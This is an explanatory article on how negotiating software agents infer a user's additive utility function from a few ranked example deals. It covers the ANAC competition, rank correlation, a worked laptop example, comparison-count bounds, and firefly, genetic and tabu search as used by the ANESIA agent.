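# Inferring a user's utility function from a few ranked examples

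## What the agent is given and what it must work out

Automated negotiation is the study of software agents that bargain on behalf of people. *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis, 2020) gives an example from earlier work, in which a buyer's agent might settle the price of a product with a seller's agent while taking account of the buyer's preferences over colour, payment method and delivery time. To bargain well, the agent needs a model of its user's preferences. Most of the older literature assumed that the agent had a complete model, but in practice users are more likely to rank a few representative deals. The agent then has to infer from those rankings how the user would rank all the other deals.

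The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a yearly international contest, made this inference the challenge of its main league in 2019. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019*, give two reasons for the choice: people do not necessarily know their own preferences in numerical form, and there are practical limits to how much an agent can ask them. Decision analysts face the same problem outside negotiation when they help someone rank a long list of options, and several of the methods come from their field.

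### Outcomes and rankings

An issue is one feature on which the possible results differ, such as price or delivery time. An outcome is one complete result, with a value for every issue. *Using the Genius Framework for Running Autonomous Negotiating Parties* (Baarslag, Pasman and colleagues, 2019), the manual for the simulator behind ANAC, gives the example of buying a computer, where the issues are the laptop, the hard disk and the monitor. The hard disk can hold 60, 80 or 120 gigabytes, and a Dell with an 80-gigabyte disk and a 17-inch monitor is one outcome. The number of outcomes grows quickly as issues are added. In *Automated Negotiations under User Preference Uncertainty*, Tsimpoukis, Baarslag and colleagues simulated an energy cooperative whose residents trade electricity with one another. There were 147 outcomes with three issues and 7,203 with five.

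A user cannot be expected to put 7,203 contracts in order. *Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining* (Bonatti, Faella and Sauro, 2014) describes a smartphone buyer, Alice, who wants a software agent to sift a huge list of offers for her. The agent needs a total order over the offers, and Alice soon finds that supplying one takes about as much effort as comparing all the phones herself. A user can reasonably supply a partial ranking, which orders some outcomes and leaves the rest unranked. A ranking of n outcomes amounts to n − 1 comparisons between neighbours, which imply all the other comparisons among those n.

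An unranked pair differs from a tie, in which the user finds both options equally good. Bonatti and colleagues give the example of Bob, who wants piano lessons and has offers from two teachers. He can rank each teacher's own options, but he cannot say whether Mary's class of three is better than Carl's one-to-one lessons until he has attended the trial lessons. If he found the two equally good, he could flip a coin. Most negotiation research deals with a milder gap, in which the user has a complete order but the agent has seen only part of it. This was the case in ANAC, where the organisers generated each ranking from a full set of preferences that they kept hidden.

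### Utility, ordinal and cardinal

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the user prefers. Negotiation researchers usually scale it from 0 to 1. Information about which outcome is better is called ordinal, and information about how much better is called cardinal. Economists have used the two words roughly this way since Hicks and Allen introduced them in the 1930s.

A ranking shows which deals a user prefers but not by how much, and a negotiating agent often needs to know both. Suppose a user ranks deal A above deal B above deal C. Utilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 fit that order, and so do 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. If walking away is worth 0.5 to the user, the agent should refuse B in the first case and accept it in the second. In ANAC, each agent received only a ranking, but its score was the value that the hidden utility function gave to the deal it reached, according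 to the call for entries (Baarslag, 2019, *CFP*). An agent that reached no deal received a fixed fallback value between 0 and 1, so it had to judge whether an offer was worth more than that.

### The additive formula

A utility function over thousands of outcomes could in principle need thousands of separate numbers. The usual way to cut this down is to assume that utility is additive, meaning that each issue has its own score and the total is a weighted sum of the scores:

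U(outcome) = w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂ + … + wₘ × vₘ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ = 1

Here m is the number of issues, vᵢ is the score of the outcome's value on issue i, and wᵢ is the weight of that issue. When the worst value on an issue scores 0 and the best scores 1, the weight is the utility the user gains when that issue moves from worst to best and nothing else changes.

Ten issues with five values each produce nearly ten million outcomes, but the additive form describes all of them with fifty scores and ten weights. It does this by assuming that the issues are independent. In an example from Baarslag and colleagues, a buyer scores Apple at 0.7 and Dell at 0.4 however much memory the computer has. A buyer who cares about the brand only when the machine is expensive does not fit the formula. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, call the independence assumption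 rather strong and attribute the additive form's popularity to its intuitive interpretation and relatively easy computation. The form has stayed popular. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) also uses weights and issue scores to model the other party in a negotiation.

### Why users rank examples and do not state weights

An agent that lacks the weights could ask the user for them. Decision analysts call this direct preference information. With indirect preference information, the user judges whole examples and a program infers the weights from those judgments. Greco and colleagues favour the indirect kind because it takes less mental effort and because users may find it hard to see how a set of weights leads to a ranking. Tsimpoukis and colleagues similarly argue that a user may struggle to give a precise utility for an energy contract but find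 it easy to say which of two contracts is better.

Asking people for weights takes effort, and the weights they state also tend to be wrong. In the additive formula, a weight depends on the range of values on offer. If all the laptops on the market are priced within ten euros of each other, price should carry almost no weight, even for a buyer who is careful with money. People asked for importance weights mostly ignore this. Fischer's two experiments, in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), found that directly stated weights did not change with the range. Weights from two more careful methods did change, though less than the formula requires. In one method, people make explicit trade-offs between issues; in the other, they judge how much the swing from worst to best on one issue matters compared with the swings on the others.

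Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, shows how a $200 difference in price can wrongly decide which car someone buys. The buyer is choosing among three cars priced at $16,100, $16,000 and $15,900, and gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. On every issue the best car scores 10 and the worst 0. The cheapest car, a Cavalier, is worst or joint worst on everything but price, but it scores 7.0 overall, against about 4.1 for the Saturn and 3.0 for the Accord (Monat prints 0.3 for the Accord, evidently a slip). Monat calculates that if the buyer adjusts the weights fully to the ranges, the weight on price drops to about 0.18, and the Accord wins easily. If the weights are adjusted 62 per cent of the way, which is what Fischer measured for the swing method, the Cavalier still wins, 5.07 to 4.94.

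Monat would let people keep their importance weights but change the scales, so that 0 and 10 stand for the worst and best prices in the buyer's experience rather than in the showroom. He does not conclude that users should rank examples. Ranking avoids the problem differently because the user compares complete deals, including their actual prices, and never has to say what "price" is worth in general. The evidence that inferred weights are more accurate is encouraging but limited. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights obtained by regression were less biased than weights people stated as ratios, but were still biased.

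### A laptop deal with three unknown weights

A laptop purchase is a small enough example to work out by hand. The deal has three yes/no issues: low price (P), fast delivery (D) and long warranty (W). The agent knows from the start that "yes" is better on each, so "yes" scores 1 and "no" scores 0. Only the weights p, d and w are unknown. They are non-negative and sum to 1. Tsimpoukis and colleagues treat this setting, where the agent knows the issue scores but not the weights, as a special case of their own problem.

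The utility of a deal is then the sum of the weights of the features it has:

| Outcome | Utility | Place in the user's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0 | unranked |
| W alone | w | third |
| D alone | d | second |
| P alone | p | first |
| D and W | d + w | unranked |
| P and W | p + w | unranked |
| P and D | p + d | unranked |
| All three | 1 | unranked |

The user has ranked P alone above D alone above W alone, so the weights satisfy p > d > w. Two sellers now make their final offers. One offers a low price, slow delivery and a short warranty, which is P alone. The other charges a high price but offers fast delivery and a long warranty, which is D and W together. The agent must take one of the two, and the right choice depends on whether p is larger than d + w. The user has never compared these two deals, and the ranking is consistent with either answer.

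### Measuring agreement between two rankings

To look for suitable weights, an agent needs a measure of how well any candidate set reproduces the user's order. Bagga and colleagues use the Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. When neither ranking contains ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of g²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of ranked outcomes and g, worked out for each outcome, is the difference between its places in the two rankings.

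The candidate p = 0.5, d = 0.2, w = 0.3 ranks P alone first, W alone second and D alone third, whereas the user ranked D alone second and W alone third. P alone has the same place in both rankings, so its g is 0. The other two are each one place out, so the squares of g sum to 2. With n = 3, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5.

Researchers use Spearman correlation for two purposes that are easy to confuse. Bagga and colleagues apply it to the examples the user ranked, to measure how well a candidate fits what the agent has seen. Tsimpoukis and colleagues apply it to every possible outcome, to measure how well the estimate matches the user's real preferences. They know those preferences only because they wrote them into the simulation, so an agent with a real user can calculate the first correlation but not the second. The correlation also ignores how large the differences in utility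 are. When Tsimpoukis and colleagues gave their estimator a ranking of all the outcomes, the correlation reached 1, but two other measures that depend on the actual utilities still fell short of their targets.

### What the agent might do next

The agent can fit one utility function and act on it. Bagga and colleagues' agent does this, estimating the user's utility once, before the bargaining starts, to avoid continually questioning the user. Greco and colleagues instead consider every function that fits, and treat one outcome as necessarily at least as good as another only if all of these functions rate it at least as high. *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models* weighs the candidate functions by probability, turning the user's ordinal preferences into random utility values whose randomness reflects the remaining uncertainty. The agent can also ask the user for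 more information, which the 2020 edition of ANAC allowed with a penalty for each request.

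## How much of the full ordering a short ranking settles

Researchers agree that many utility functions usually fit a short ranking, but they disagree about what the agent should do with it. Corrente, Greco and Słowiński (2012), in *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations*, call a function compatible if it reproduces the decisions the user gave as examples, and point out that each compatible function can give a different answer to the same problem. The preference model is underdetermined when compatible functions differ in how they order outcomes the user did not rank. The laptop deal is small enough to count exactly what the user's ranking leaves open.

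### Counting the orderings

There are 8! = 40,320 strict orderings of the eight laptop deals, and additive utility rules out nearly all of them. Suppose first that the agent assumes additivity but does not know whether the user prefers "yes" or "no" on each issue. Three facts then determine the whole order: the preferred direction on each issue (2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities), the order of the issues by importance (6), and whether the most important issue outweighs the other two together (2). That makes 8 × 6 × 2 = 96 possible orderings.

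The agent in the example knows that "yes" is better on every issue, so only 6 × 2 = 12 orderings remain. The user's ranking of P alone above D alone above W alone gives the order of importance and leaves 2. These differ in whether price outweighs delivery and warranty together, which it does exactly when p is more than 1/2, because the weights sum to 1.

| Place | If p is more than 1/2 | If p is less than 1/2 |
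|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | All three |
| 2 | P and D | P and D |
| 3 | P and W | P and W |
| 4 | **P alone** | **D and W** |
| 5 | **D and W** | **P alone** |
| 6 | D alone | D alone |
| 7 | W alone | W alone |
| 8 | None of the three | None of the three |

The two orderings differ only in that the deals in places 4 and 5 are swapped. Each is one place out, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(8 × 63) = 0.976. An agent that settled on the wrong ordering would look almost perfect by this measure but would buy the wrong laptop, because the two deals on offer, P alone and D with W, are the ones that are swapped.

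Eight deals make 28 pairs, and the ranking covers three of them. In another 19 pairs, one deal has every feature of the other and at least one more, so the agent can infer the answer without asking. Three more pairs follow from cancelling a shared feature. For example, P and D together beat P and W together because D beats W. Another two follow because adding a feature to the better deal cannot hurt it, so P and W together beat D alone. That settles 27 pairs, three from the user's ranking and 24 that the agent inferred with the help of its assumptions.

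A short ranking leaves many more orderings possible as the number of issues grows. Mathematicians have studied the same counting problem as comparative probability, where the features become events and the weights become their probabilities. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists the results under *Number of comparative probability orderings on all subsets of n elements*. If the user ranks all the deals that have a single feature, 2 orderings remain with three yes/no issues, 14 with four, 516 with five, 124,187 with six and 214,580,603 with seven. Many of these orderings differ in only a few pairs, so the count overstates the agent's uncertainty.

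### The region of compatible weights

The same result has a geometric form. Three non-negative weights that sum to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, whose corners stand for users who care about only one issue. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, use this triangle to show what a comparison does. When the user prefers outcome x to outcome y, the weights must satisfy

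w₁ × (v₁(x) − v₁(y)) + … + wₘ × (vₘ(x) − vₘ(y)) > 0

Because the agent knows the scores, each ranked pair of outcomes gives a linear inequality in the weights. The inequality divides the triangle of possible weights along a straight line, and the user's weights lie on one side. The utility functions compatible with the ranking are those in the region that satisfies every inequality. With more than three issues, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape and the lines become flat surfaces. If the agent did not know the scores, it could treat each weighted score as a single unknown, and the inequalities would stay linear.

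The user's ranking narrows the laptop triangle to a compatible region with one sixth of its area. The region's corners, written as (p, d, w), are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The line p = 1/2 divides the region, and three quarters of the region's area is on the side where P alone wins. The ranking doesn't favour any compatible point over another, so it gives no reason to treat these areas as probabilities.

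If the agent drew the cut for every possible comparison, they would divide the space of weights into cells. Maclagan's *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n* shows that for yes/no issues, each cell corresponds to one strict additive ordering. Crossing a wall between two cells reverses one comparison, along with any others that differ from it only by features both deals share.

A cell is a region, so even a complete ranking does not determine the weights. Suppose the user ranks all eight deals and puts P alone above D and W together. Weights for P, D and W of 0.51, 0.30 and 0.19 produce that ranking, but so do weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. P alone is worth 0.51 under the first set and 0.90 under the second, so the agent may still not know whether it is better than walking away. More comparisons between these deals can't help, because the user has already ranked them all.

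A strict ranking of finitely many outcomes produces finitely many strict inequalities, and weights that satisfy them all still do after a small enough change. *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (Chevyrev, Searles and Slinko, 2011) accordingly describes each such ordering as the interior of a polytope, a solid with flat faces. A longer list of outcomes, with finer steps in price for example, adds inequalities and can shrink the region of possible weights, but strict answers about a finite list never reduce it to a point.

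Ties are more informative. If the user said that P alone and D and W together were equally good, p would have to be exactly 1/2. With enough ties, only one set of weights may fit. *Unique subjective probability on finite sets* (1989) reports that few orderings determine the weights uniquely when there are few items, but that the number grows rapidly as items are added. To report a tie, though, the user has to recognise exact equality, which is hard when comparing contracts.

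### How many comparisons it takes

No yes/no question is guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the remaining orderings, which sets a minimum number of answers for any method of asking. Twelve orderings need at least four answers in the worst case, because three answers can distinguish only eight. Seven yes/no issues give 128 possible deals, and an agent that assumed nothing about the user would need at least 717 answers to be sure of ranking them correctly. If it assumed additivity and knew that the user preferred "yes" on every issue, the minimum would drop to 40.

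Which comparisons the user makes matters as much as how many. If the user ranks P alone over D and W together, and D alone over W alone, those two comparisons settle the whole laptop order. The original ranking also amounted to two comparisons between neighbours, but it left a pair open. Christian, Conder and Slinko prove in *Flippable Pairs and Subset Comparisons in Comparative Probability Orderings* that determining an additive ordering over n yes/no issues takes at least n − 1 comparisons, and that n − 1 are enough for many orderings.

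Other orderings need far more comparisons, because the agent has to confirm every wall of the cell. If it skips one, the ordering on the other side of that wall still fits. Chevyrev and colleagues prove that the largest number of walls for n issues is at least the Fibonacci number Fₙ₊₁. With ten issues, the easiest orderings need nine comparisons, while the hardest need at least 89, even for someone who already knows the user's full order and only has to prove it.

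Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, compare random questions with chosen ones. They place each of n objects at a known point in a space of d dimensions and assume the user prefers objects closer to an ideal point. Linear utility is a special case. They also assume the user's answers are always consistent with one ranking. Under these assumptions, the number of possible rankings grows like n²ᵈ, far more slowly than n!.

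Choosing comparisons at random is inefficient. In d dimensions, at least d particular comparisons form the boundary of the user's cell, and a random sample must include all of them to identify the full ranking. The probability of that is at most the sampled fraction of pairs raised to the power d. With 100 objects and ten dimensions, a 50% chance of identifying the ranking requires more than 4,600 of the 4,950 possible comparisons.

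Jamieson and Nowak's alternative takes the objects one at a time in random order and asks a question only if the earlier answers do not imply the reply. Once k objects are in order, the chance that the earlier answers do not settle a given comparison with a new object is of order d/k². There are k such comparisons, so placing the new object takes about d/k questions. Over all the objects, the total is of order d log n. In simulations with 100 objects, the method never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum number of questions. In ten dimensions, that minimum is about 100.

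The saving is an average over all the possible rankings. In two or more dimensions, some arrangements still require at least n − 1 questions. The proof also assumes that the objects are in general position, meaning they have no special alignments, but contracts built from a fixed menu of values line up in a grid. The rate of growth still looks similar for yes/no issues. With d such issues, n is 2ᵈ, so d log n is proportional to d². *The Enumeration of Comparative Probability Relations* (1976) gives bounds implying that the logarithm of the number of additive orderings also grows as d².

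A short ranking is much better at approximating the full order than at identifying it exactly. Jamieson and Nowak also consider a user who correctly ranks m objects picked at random. Any full ordering that fits both this ranking and the geometry then misorders, on average, at most a fraction of order d/m² of all pairs, so doubling the length of the ranking cuts the bound to a quarter.

Ge and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for additive utility. If the user's answers contain no errors, the number of random comparisons needed to predict new answers at a given error rate grows only in proportion to the number of weights. But this guarantee applies only to new pairs drawn from the same source as the examples. The sellers in the laptop example did not pick their offers at random, and they produced the only pair the agent could not predict.

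Learning the weights themselves is harder. Ge and colleagues construct a case in which no number of examples is enough, because one option in every pair is better on all the issues. The agent could have predicted each answer, so it learns nothing. The case is extreme, but 19 of the 28 laptop pairs are uninformative for much the same reason. If the agent can design its own questions, it can cut the region of possible weights roughly in half with each one. It then needs on the order of m log(√m/ε) questions to estimate m weights to within a distance ε of their true values.

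Mistakes increase the number of questions needed. Ge and colleagues repeat each question and take the majority answer, which works if the mistakes are independent. Jamieson and Nowak note that a single person may give the same wrong answer every time. They designed a version of their method for such errors and tested it on human judgments of how similar 100 sounds were. With a two-dimensional map of the sounds, it used only 14.5 per cent of the comparisons, but its rankings disagreed with 31 per cent of the human judgments. The map disagreed with 23 per cent, so most of the error came from the map.

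### What the additive assumption buys

These reductions all depend on the assumed form of the utility function. If the agent assumed only that adding a feature always makes a laptop better, 8 laptop orderings would fit the user's ranking instead of 2. It could no longer conclude from D beating W that P and D together beat P and W together, because a low price might make a long warranty more valuable.

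Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that finding the exact option that maximises the sum of two people's utilities takes, in the worst case, a number of comparisons exponential in the number of objectives. The result is for monotone utility functions, which never go down when an outcome improves on some objective and gets no worse on the others.

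The proof uses options that do equally well on half the objectives and score zero on the rest. With 20 objectives, there are 184,756 of these. None is better than another on every objective, so a monotone function can assign 1 to any selection of them and 0 to the other available options. Finding out whether two people's selections overlap takes communication proportional to the number of options. A simpler argument covers a single user who likes exactly one option. If the agent can ask only about available options, each question rules out at most two, so it may need more than 92,000 questions.

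The bound concerns worst cases and exact answers, and few real users have such peculiar tastes. But it shows that assuming only that "more is better" does not guarantee that a manageable number of answers will be enough. The agent needs a further assumption that lets it use the pairs the user compared to infer preferences in the pairs the user did not. Additivity is one such assumption, though the bound is not evidence that people's preferences are additive.

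For additive utility, Zilberstein and colleagues prove a much lower minimum, on the order of d log(1/ε) comparisons for d objectives and an error of ε. They also asked 26 people to compare possible results of a heart transplant system with six objectives. Their method, which chooses each question based on earlier answers, needed about 40 questions per person on average (range 17 to 74). In simulations of the same size, 250 random questions were not enough to reach the target accuracy. The fitted functions correctly predicted 75.8 per cent of the participants' answers to ten further questions. Some of the wrong predictions may be due to close calls or careless answers, and others may be due to preferences that are not additive.

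## Searching for one utility function that fits the ranking

When many utility functions fit a ranking, the simplest thing an agent can do is find one of them and act on it. This suits negotiation well, because the agent must value each offer it receives and either accept it or propose something else, often with only a minute for the whole negotiation. One function supplies every value it needs. If the agent kept several functions that gave different values, it would also need a rule for reconciling them.

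A common way to find such a function is stochastic search. A program generates candidate functions at random, scores each by how well it reproduces the user's ranking (its fitness), and uses the scores to decide which candidates to try next. In population-based search, the program keeps many candidates at once and copies, mixes and randomly changes them to improve them.

The method works with almost any kind of utility function, because to score a candidate the program only has to calculate the utility of each ranked outcome, sort the outcomes and compare the result with the user's order. It does not need a gradient (the direction in which a small change to the weights would improve the fit fastest), and utility does not have to be additive. If a developer thinks a buyer cares about the brand only when the machine is expensive, the developer can add a term for that combination and run the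 same search. *A Mediation for Multi-Issue Negotiation with Genetic Algorithm* (Kawata, Yasui and colleagues, 2019) describes a related use, in which a mediator asks each party for partial rankings and narrows down the possible deals with a genetic method that does not require linear utility.

The search also needs no further input from the user. It runs once, before the bargaining starts, and returns an answer even if the user made a mistake in the ranking. If no function of the assumed form is compatible with the ranking, the search returns the candidate that comes closest.

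If the utility function can take any form, not just an additive one, more orderings fit the same ranking. The search would run just as easily, but its answer would be one pick from a larger set.

### The problem that ANESIA solves

Bagga and colleagues call their agent ANESIA, short for "Adaptive NEgotiation model for a Self-Interested Autonomous agent". It receives a ranking of some randomly chosen outcomes and looks for the function U′ that solves this problem:

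maximise ρ(order of the ranked outcomes under U′, order given by the user)

over all weights w and issue scores v, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ = 1

Here ρ is the Spearman correlation. ANESIA has to find the issue scores as well as the weights. A standard test case in the Genius simulator, also about buying a laptop, has three issues with three values each, which gives 27 outcomes and 12 unknowns (three weights and nine scores).

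In the laptop deal with three unknown weights, the user ranked P alone first, D alone second and W alone third. Candidate utility functions can put these three deals in six orders, each corresponding to one sixth of the triangle of possible weights.

| Order under the candidate | Sum of g² | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| P, D, W | 0 | 1 |
| D, P, W | 2 | 0.5 |
| P, W, D | 2 | 0.5 |
| D, W, P | 6 | −0.5 |
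| W, P, D | 6 | −0.5 |
| W, D, P | 8 | −1 |

Fitness therefore takes only the values 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. It is constant within each sixth of the triangle and jumps at the borders. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a method that followed it would not move. This is a strong argument for stochastic search, which can compare distant candidates without a gradient. Gradient methods need a smoother objective. According to Aydoğan and colleagues, winkyAgent, another entrant in the 2019 competition, estimated preferences by gradient descent. It must therefore have minimised something other than the rank correlation.

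A longer ranking lets the search improve a candidate in smaller steps. With ten ranked outcomes, the correlation can take up to 166 values, and the smallest step between them is about 0.012. But every function that reproduces the whole ranking scores exactly 1, however long the ranking is.

### The firefly algorithm, step by step

In an earlier version of their paper, Bagga and colleagues solved the problem with cuckoo search. In each generation, this algorithm replaces the worst candidates using Lévy flights, random moves that are mostly short but occasionally very long. They ran it with 100 candidates for 2,000 generations. The current version of the paper uses the firefly algorithm with 20 candidates for 200 generations, about a fiftieth as much searching.

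Yang (2009), in *Firefly Algorithms for Multimodal Optimization*, describes the method. Each firefly is a candidate solution, and its position is the candidate's list of numbers, which for ANESIA are the weights and issue scores. Its brightness is its fitness. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Place the fireflies at random and calculate how bright each one is.
2. Compare the fireflies in pairs, and move the dimmer one of each pair towards the brighter one. If no other firefly is brighter than a given one, move it at random.
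3. Recalculate the brightness of the fireflies that moved.
4. Record the best position found, and repeat from step 2 until the generations run out.

The formula for moving firefly i towards a brighter firefly j is

xᵢ ← xᵢ + β₀ × e^(−γr²) × (xⱼ − xᵢ) + α × (random number − ½)

where r is the distance between the two. The middle term is the attraction. The number β₀ is the attractiveness of a firefly at distance zero, and γ, the absorption, determines how quickly attraction fades with distance, as light does in fog. The last term adds a random step. Its random number lies between 0 and 1, and α sets the size of the step.

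Bagga and colleagues set β₀ to 1.0 and γ to 0.01. The attraction changes substantially over a distance of 1/√γ, which is 10 here. The corners of the laptop triangle are only about 1.4 apart, so the attraction between them is e^(−0.02), or 0.98. A dim firefly at one corner would jump 98 per cent of the way to a bright one at another. Candidates can be farther apart in larger problems. With ten issues of five values each, there are sixty unknowns, and if each lies between 0 and 1, two random candidates attract each other with a strength of about 0.90.

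Suppose one firefly is at (p, d, w) = (0.50, 0.20, 0.30), which has a fitness of 0.5 because it ranks W above D. Another is at (0.52, 0.30, 0.18), which reproduces the user's ranking and has a fitness of 1. The attraction moves the first almost exactly onto the second, and then the random term shifts it. In Yang's tests α is 0.2, so each weight can shift by up to 0.1. If the shifts are +0.04, −0.02 and +0.01, the firefly lands at (0.56, 0.28, 0.19). Dividing by the total to make the weights sum to 1 again gives about (0.54, 0.27, 0.18). If the shifts are −0.06, +0.03 and +0.02, the normalized result is about (0.46, 0.33, 0.20).

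Both positions have a fitness of 1 and differ only because of the random step. With the first, the agent would buy the cheap laptop (P alone), but with the second it would buy the one with fast delivery and a long warranty, because 0.33 + 0.20 is more than 0.46.

ANESIA's settings for the firefly algorithm suit a search for one good answer, but they make it unlikely that the swarm will spread out over all the functions that fit. Supporters of the algorithm emphasise that it can explore several good regions at once. According to *A comprehensive review of firefly algorithms* (2013), the swarm divides into subgroups because nearby fireflies attract each other more strongly than distant ones. *Why the Firefly Algorithm Works?* (2018) also gives this automatic division as a reason to use the method on problems with many peaks. But with ANESIA's absorption (γ) of 0.01, distance hardly matters.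 That value is at the bottom of the usual range Yang gives, 0.01 to 100, and he explains that as γ approaches zero, every firefly can see every other and the swarm easily gathers at a single optimum.

Yang also compared the firefly algorithm with a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation, in which candidates move towards the best positions found so far. He ran each at least 100 times on ten standard test functions. On Rastrigin's function, which has many local optima, the genetic algorithm needed about 110,500 evaluations on average and found the best point in 77 per cent of runs. Particle swarm optimisation needed about 79,500 and succeeded in 90 per cent, while the firefly algorithm needed about 15,600 and succeeded in every run.

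These results are weak evidence about fitting a ranking. Yang was testing an algorithm he had invented, and the genetic algorithm he compared it with had no elitism, the common safeguard of carrying the best candidate unchanged into the next generation. Scores on the test functions also mostly improve as a candidate gets closer to the optimum, whereas rank correlation improves only in jumps. The results do suggest that Bagga and colleagues chose reasonable settings, because Yang found that 15 to 50 fireflies were enough for most problems and that the algorithm typically converged in fewer than 50 to 100 generations.

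### Genetic algorithms and tabu search

Two agents from the 2019 competition, SAGA and KakeSoba, used other kinds of search to fit a utility function. Aydoğan and colleagues report that SAGA used a genetic algorithm with Spearman correlation, and Bagga and colleagues identify KakeSoba's method as tabu search. ANAC's *Tenth International Automated Negotiating Agents Competition* (2019) credits SAGA to Yuta Hosokawa and KakeSoba to Ryohei Kawata. KakeSoba came second and SAGA third in the league by individual utility.

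A genetic algorithm selects the fitter candidates as parents, mixes their numbers to make new candidates, and then changes some numbers at random. It can take the weight on price from one parent and the weight on delivery from another, whereas a firefly can only move towards another firefly or at random. Mixing weights can combine the parents' strengths, but it can also lose them, because a weight means little except relative to the other weights.

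For example, the parents (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) both reproduce the user's laptop ranking. A child that takes its delivery weight from the second parent and the other two weights from the first has weights in the proportions 0.40, 0.15 and 0.25. It ranks W above D, so its fitness is 0.5. Averaging the parents gives (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), which fits the ranking. Averaging always works in this case because every point on the line segment between two compatible points is also compatible.

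How the algorithm mixes candidates also affects which compatible function it finds. Repeated averaging draws the candidates towards the middle of the group. If they start evenly spread over the compatible region, the middle is at about (0.61, 0.28, 0.11), where P alone wins. Swapping individual weights would not draw the candidates towards the middle in this way.

Tabu search usually works with one candidate at a time. It examines small changes to that candidate and applies the best one, even if the result is worse than before. To avoid going straight back, it keeps a list of recent moves or positions and forbids them for a while. The list is useful when fitness is flat. If all the neighbouring candidates score 0.5, their scores give no basis for choosing between them, but the ban on recent positions keeps the search moving until the score changes.

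Other estimation methods don't need this search. AgentGG, which won the league, used statistical frequency modelling. Linear programming can directly find an additive function that fits the ranking. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* includes a baseline in which a language model directly infers the other parties' score functions, not the user's.

### Which compatible function the search returns

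In the laptop example, every compatible set of weights has a fitness of 1, whether it favours P alone or D and W together, so the choice between them depends on another part of the program.

If repeated runs ended evenly spread over the compatible region, a quarter of them would choose D and W, because a quarter of the region lies on that side of the line p = 1/2. Real swarms may not spread evenly, and the way the program creates its first candidates is enough to change the proportion. For example, drawing each weight separately between 0 and 1 and dividing the three by their total produces balanced weights more often than an even spread would. With this method, half of the candidates that fit the ranking choose D and W, instead of a quarter.

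In a problem this small, the search usually has a perfect score before any firefly moves. With an even spread of starting positions, each candidate has a one in six chance of landing in the compatible region, so the chance that at least one of 20 does is about 97 per cent. If the program replaces its best candidate only when it finds a strictly better one, the first compatible candidate it records is also its final answer, and the 200 generations that follow don't change it.

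If the program instead returns a firefly from the last generation, the answer depends on how the swarm moved. Equally bright fireflies do not attract each other, so those that fit the ranking only take random steps. *A comprehensive review of firefly algorithms* notes that without attraction, the method is essentially several parallel runs of simulated annealing, a search by random steps that gradually become smaller. Any firefly that steps outside the compatible region jumps back towards one still inside and, with ANESIA's settings, lands very close to it.

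A search that moves in small steps, as tabu search often does, has a different bias, which depends on where it starts. Suppose it starts with weights that rank D first, P second and W third. To fit the user's ranking, it has to cross the line p = d. Along that line p is never more than 1/2, so a search that stops soon after crossing it will almost always choose D and W over P alone. A search that starts with P first, W second and D third crosses the line d = w, and P alone is better along three quarters of that line. The agent may therefore buy different laptops from the same user ranking.

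A developer could run the search several times with different random numbers. If the runs led to different choices between the two laptops, the agent could conclude that the ranking was not enough to determine the choice. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the ranking was enough, because all the runs might share the same bias. Even if ten runs were spread evenly over the utility functions that fit the ranking, all ten would lead to P alone about 6 per cent of the time.

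### How closely the fitted functions matched the user

Bagga and colleagues tested the fitted functions on simulated users whose true utility functions they knew. They used eight negotiation domains with two user profiles in each, and gave the agent a ranking of either 5 or 10 per cent of the outcomes. They ran each setting ten times, for 320 simulations in all.

Bagga and colleagues measured ordinal accuracy, which is how well the fitted function puts outcomes in the user's true order, and cardinal error, which is how far its utilities are from the true ones. Ordinal accuracy ranged from 0.63 to 0.90 in their table, with the lowest value in the Camera domain, although they describe all the values as at least 0.67. Accuracy was higher with the longer ranking for all 16 user profiles.

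The search recovered much of the order from a small share of the outcomes, without asking the user anything more, which is good evidence that it extracts real information about the order. But even a small share can be a long list. In a domain with 1,000 outcomes, the user would have to rank 50 outcomes at 5 per cent and 100 at 10 per cent.

Cardinal error, however, rose for 13 of the 16 profiles when the agent received twice as many ranked outcomes. The agent learned more about which deals the user preferred, but its estimates of how much the user valued them got worse.

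Flat fitness explains part of this. Even a complete ranking leaves a range of weights that all score 1, so the score doesn't separate accurate utilities from inaccurate ones among them, and a longer ranking won't necessarily bring the search closer to the user's true weights.

This explains why the error might not fall, but not why it rose so consistently. If a rise and a fall were equally likely and the 16 cases were independent, 13 or more rises would happen about 1 per cent of the time. The two profiles in each domain share the same issues, so the cases may not be fully independent. Still, chance is not a very convincing explanation, and the cause may be how the search moves through the compatible region.

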